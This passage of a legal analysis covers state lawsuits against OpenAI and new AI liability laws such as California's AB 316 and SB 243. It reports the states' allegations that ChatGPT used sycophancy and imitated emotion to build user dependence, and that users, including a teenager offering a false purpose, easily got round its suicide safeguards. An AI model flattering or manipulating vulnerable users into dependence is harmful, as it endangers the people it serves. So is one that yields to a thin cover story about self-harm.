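State governments have also sued OpenAI, and a user's misuse matters much less in their cases. Florida sued in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate suit, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependence, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

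A claim of misleading the public mostly concerns what the company told people, so a state may be able to win without proving why any one user died. Blaming users for evading safeguards could backfire, because the states allege that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get round. If a teenager can defeat a safeguard with an ordinary excuse, that supports the claim that OpenAI exaggerated its protection. The states must still show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and the company has publicly admitted several limits of its safeguards.

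These suits are in nine state courts, each applying its own state's law, so their results may conflict. The suits also cannot replace the families' cases, because penalties paid to a state do not compensate parents.

### How new laws change the defence

California passed two relevant laws in October 2025, and both took effect on January 1, 2026. One of them, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot escape liability by saying that ChatGPT acted on its own when it answered Marta.

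AB 316 still allows OpenAI to blame Marta. It expressly preserves other defences, along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. Because the law stops companies from blaming the AI, they may have more reason to blame the user. They may also still argue that they could not have foreseen a particular reply, which in practice can be hard to distinguish from arguing that the model acted on its own.

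SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

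A company covered by SB 243 can hardly argue that suicidal users are unforeseeable when the law requires it to prepare for them. The duty to refer a user to help also begins when the user expresses suicidal thoughts, so Marta's disclosure on Monday would have triggered it, and a later cover story does not cancel it.

SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol but does not require that it always work. The text does not settle how much a company must do when a user gives a false purpose, or whether a jury should reduce damages because of it. Families must still show that the violation caused the injury. A company that displayed a crisis number each time may argue that it complied, but compliance would not automatically defeat a negligence claim because the law adds to existing duties without replacing them.

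It is also unclear which cases these laws cover. SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for tasks such as customer service or technical help, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a companion. The families would answer that Adam and Alice used it as a companion for months. Both died before the law took effect, so OpenAI could not have violated it in their conversations. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, after it took effect, but he lived in Lebanon, and a court might have to decide whether the law protects users there.

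The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under US federal law. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive already defines software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. European courts will have to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when judging whether it is defective, but they may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage.
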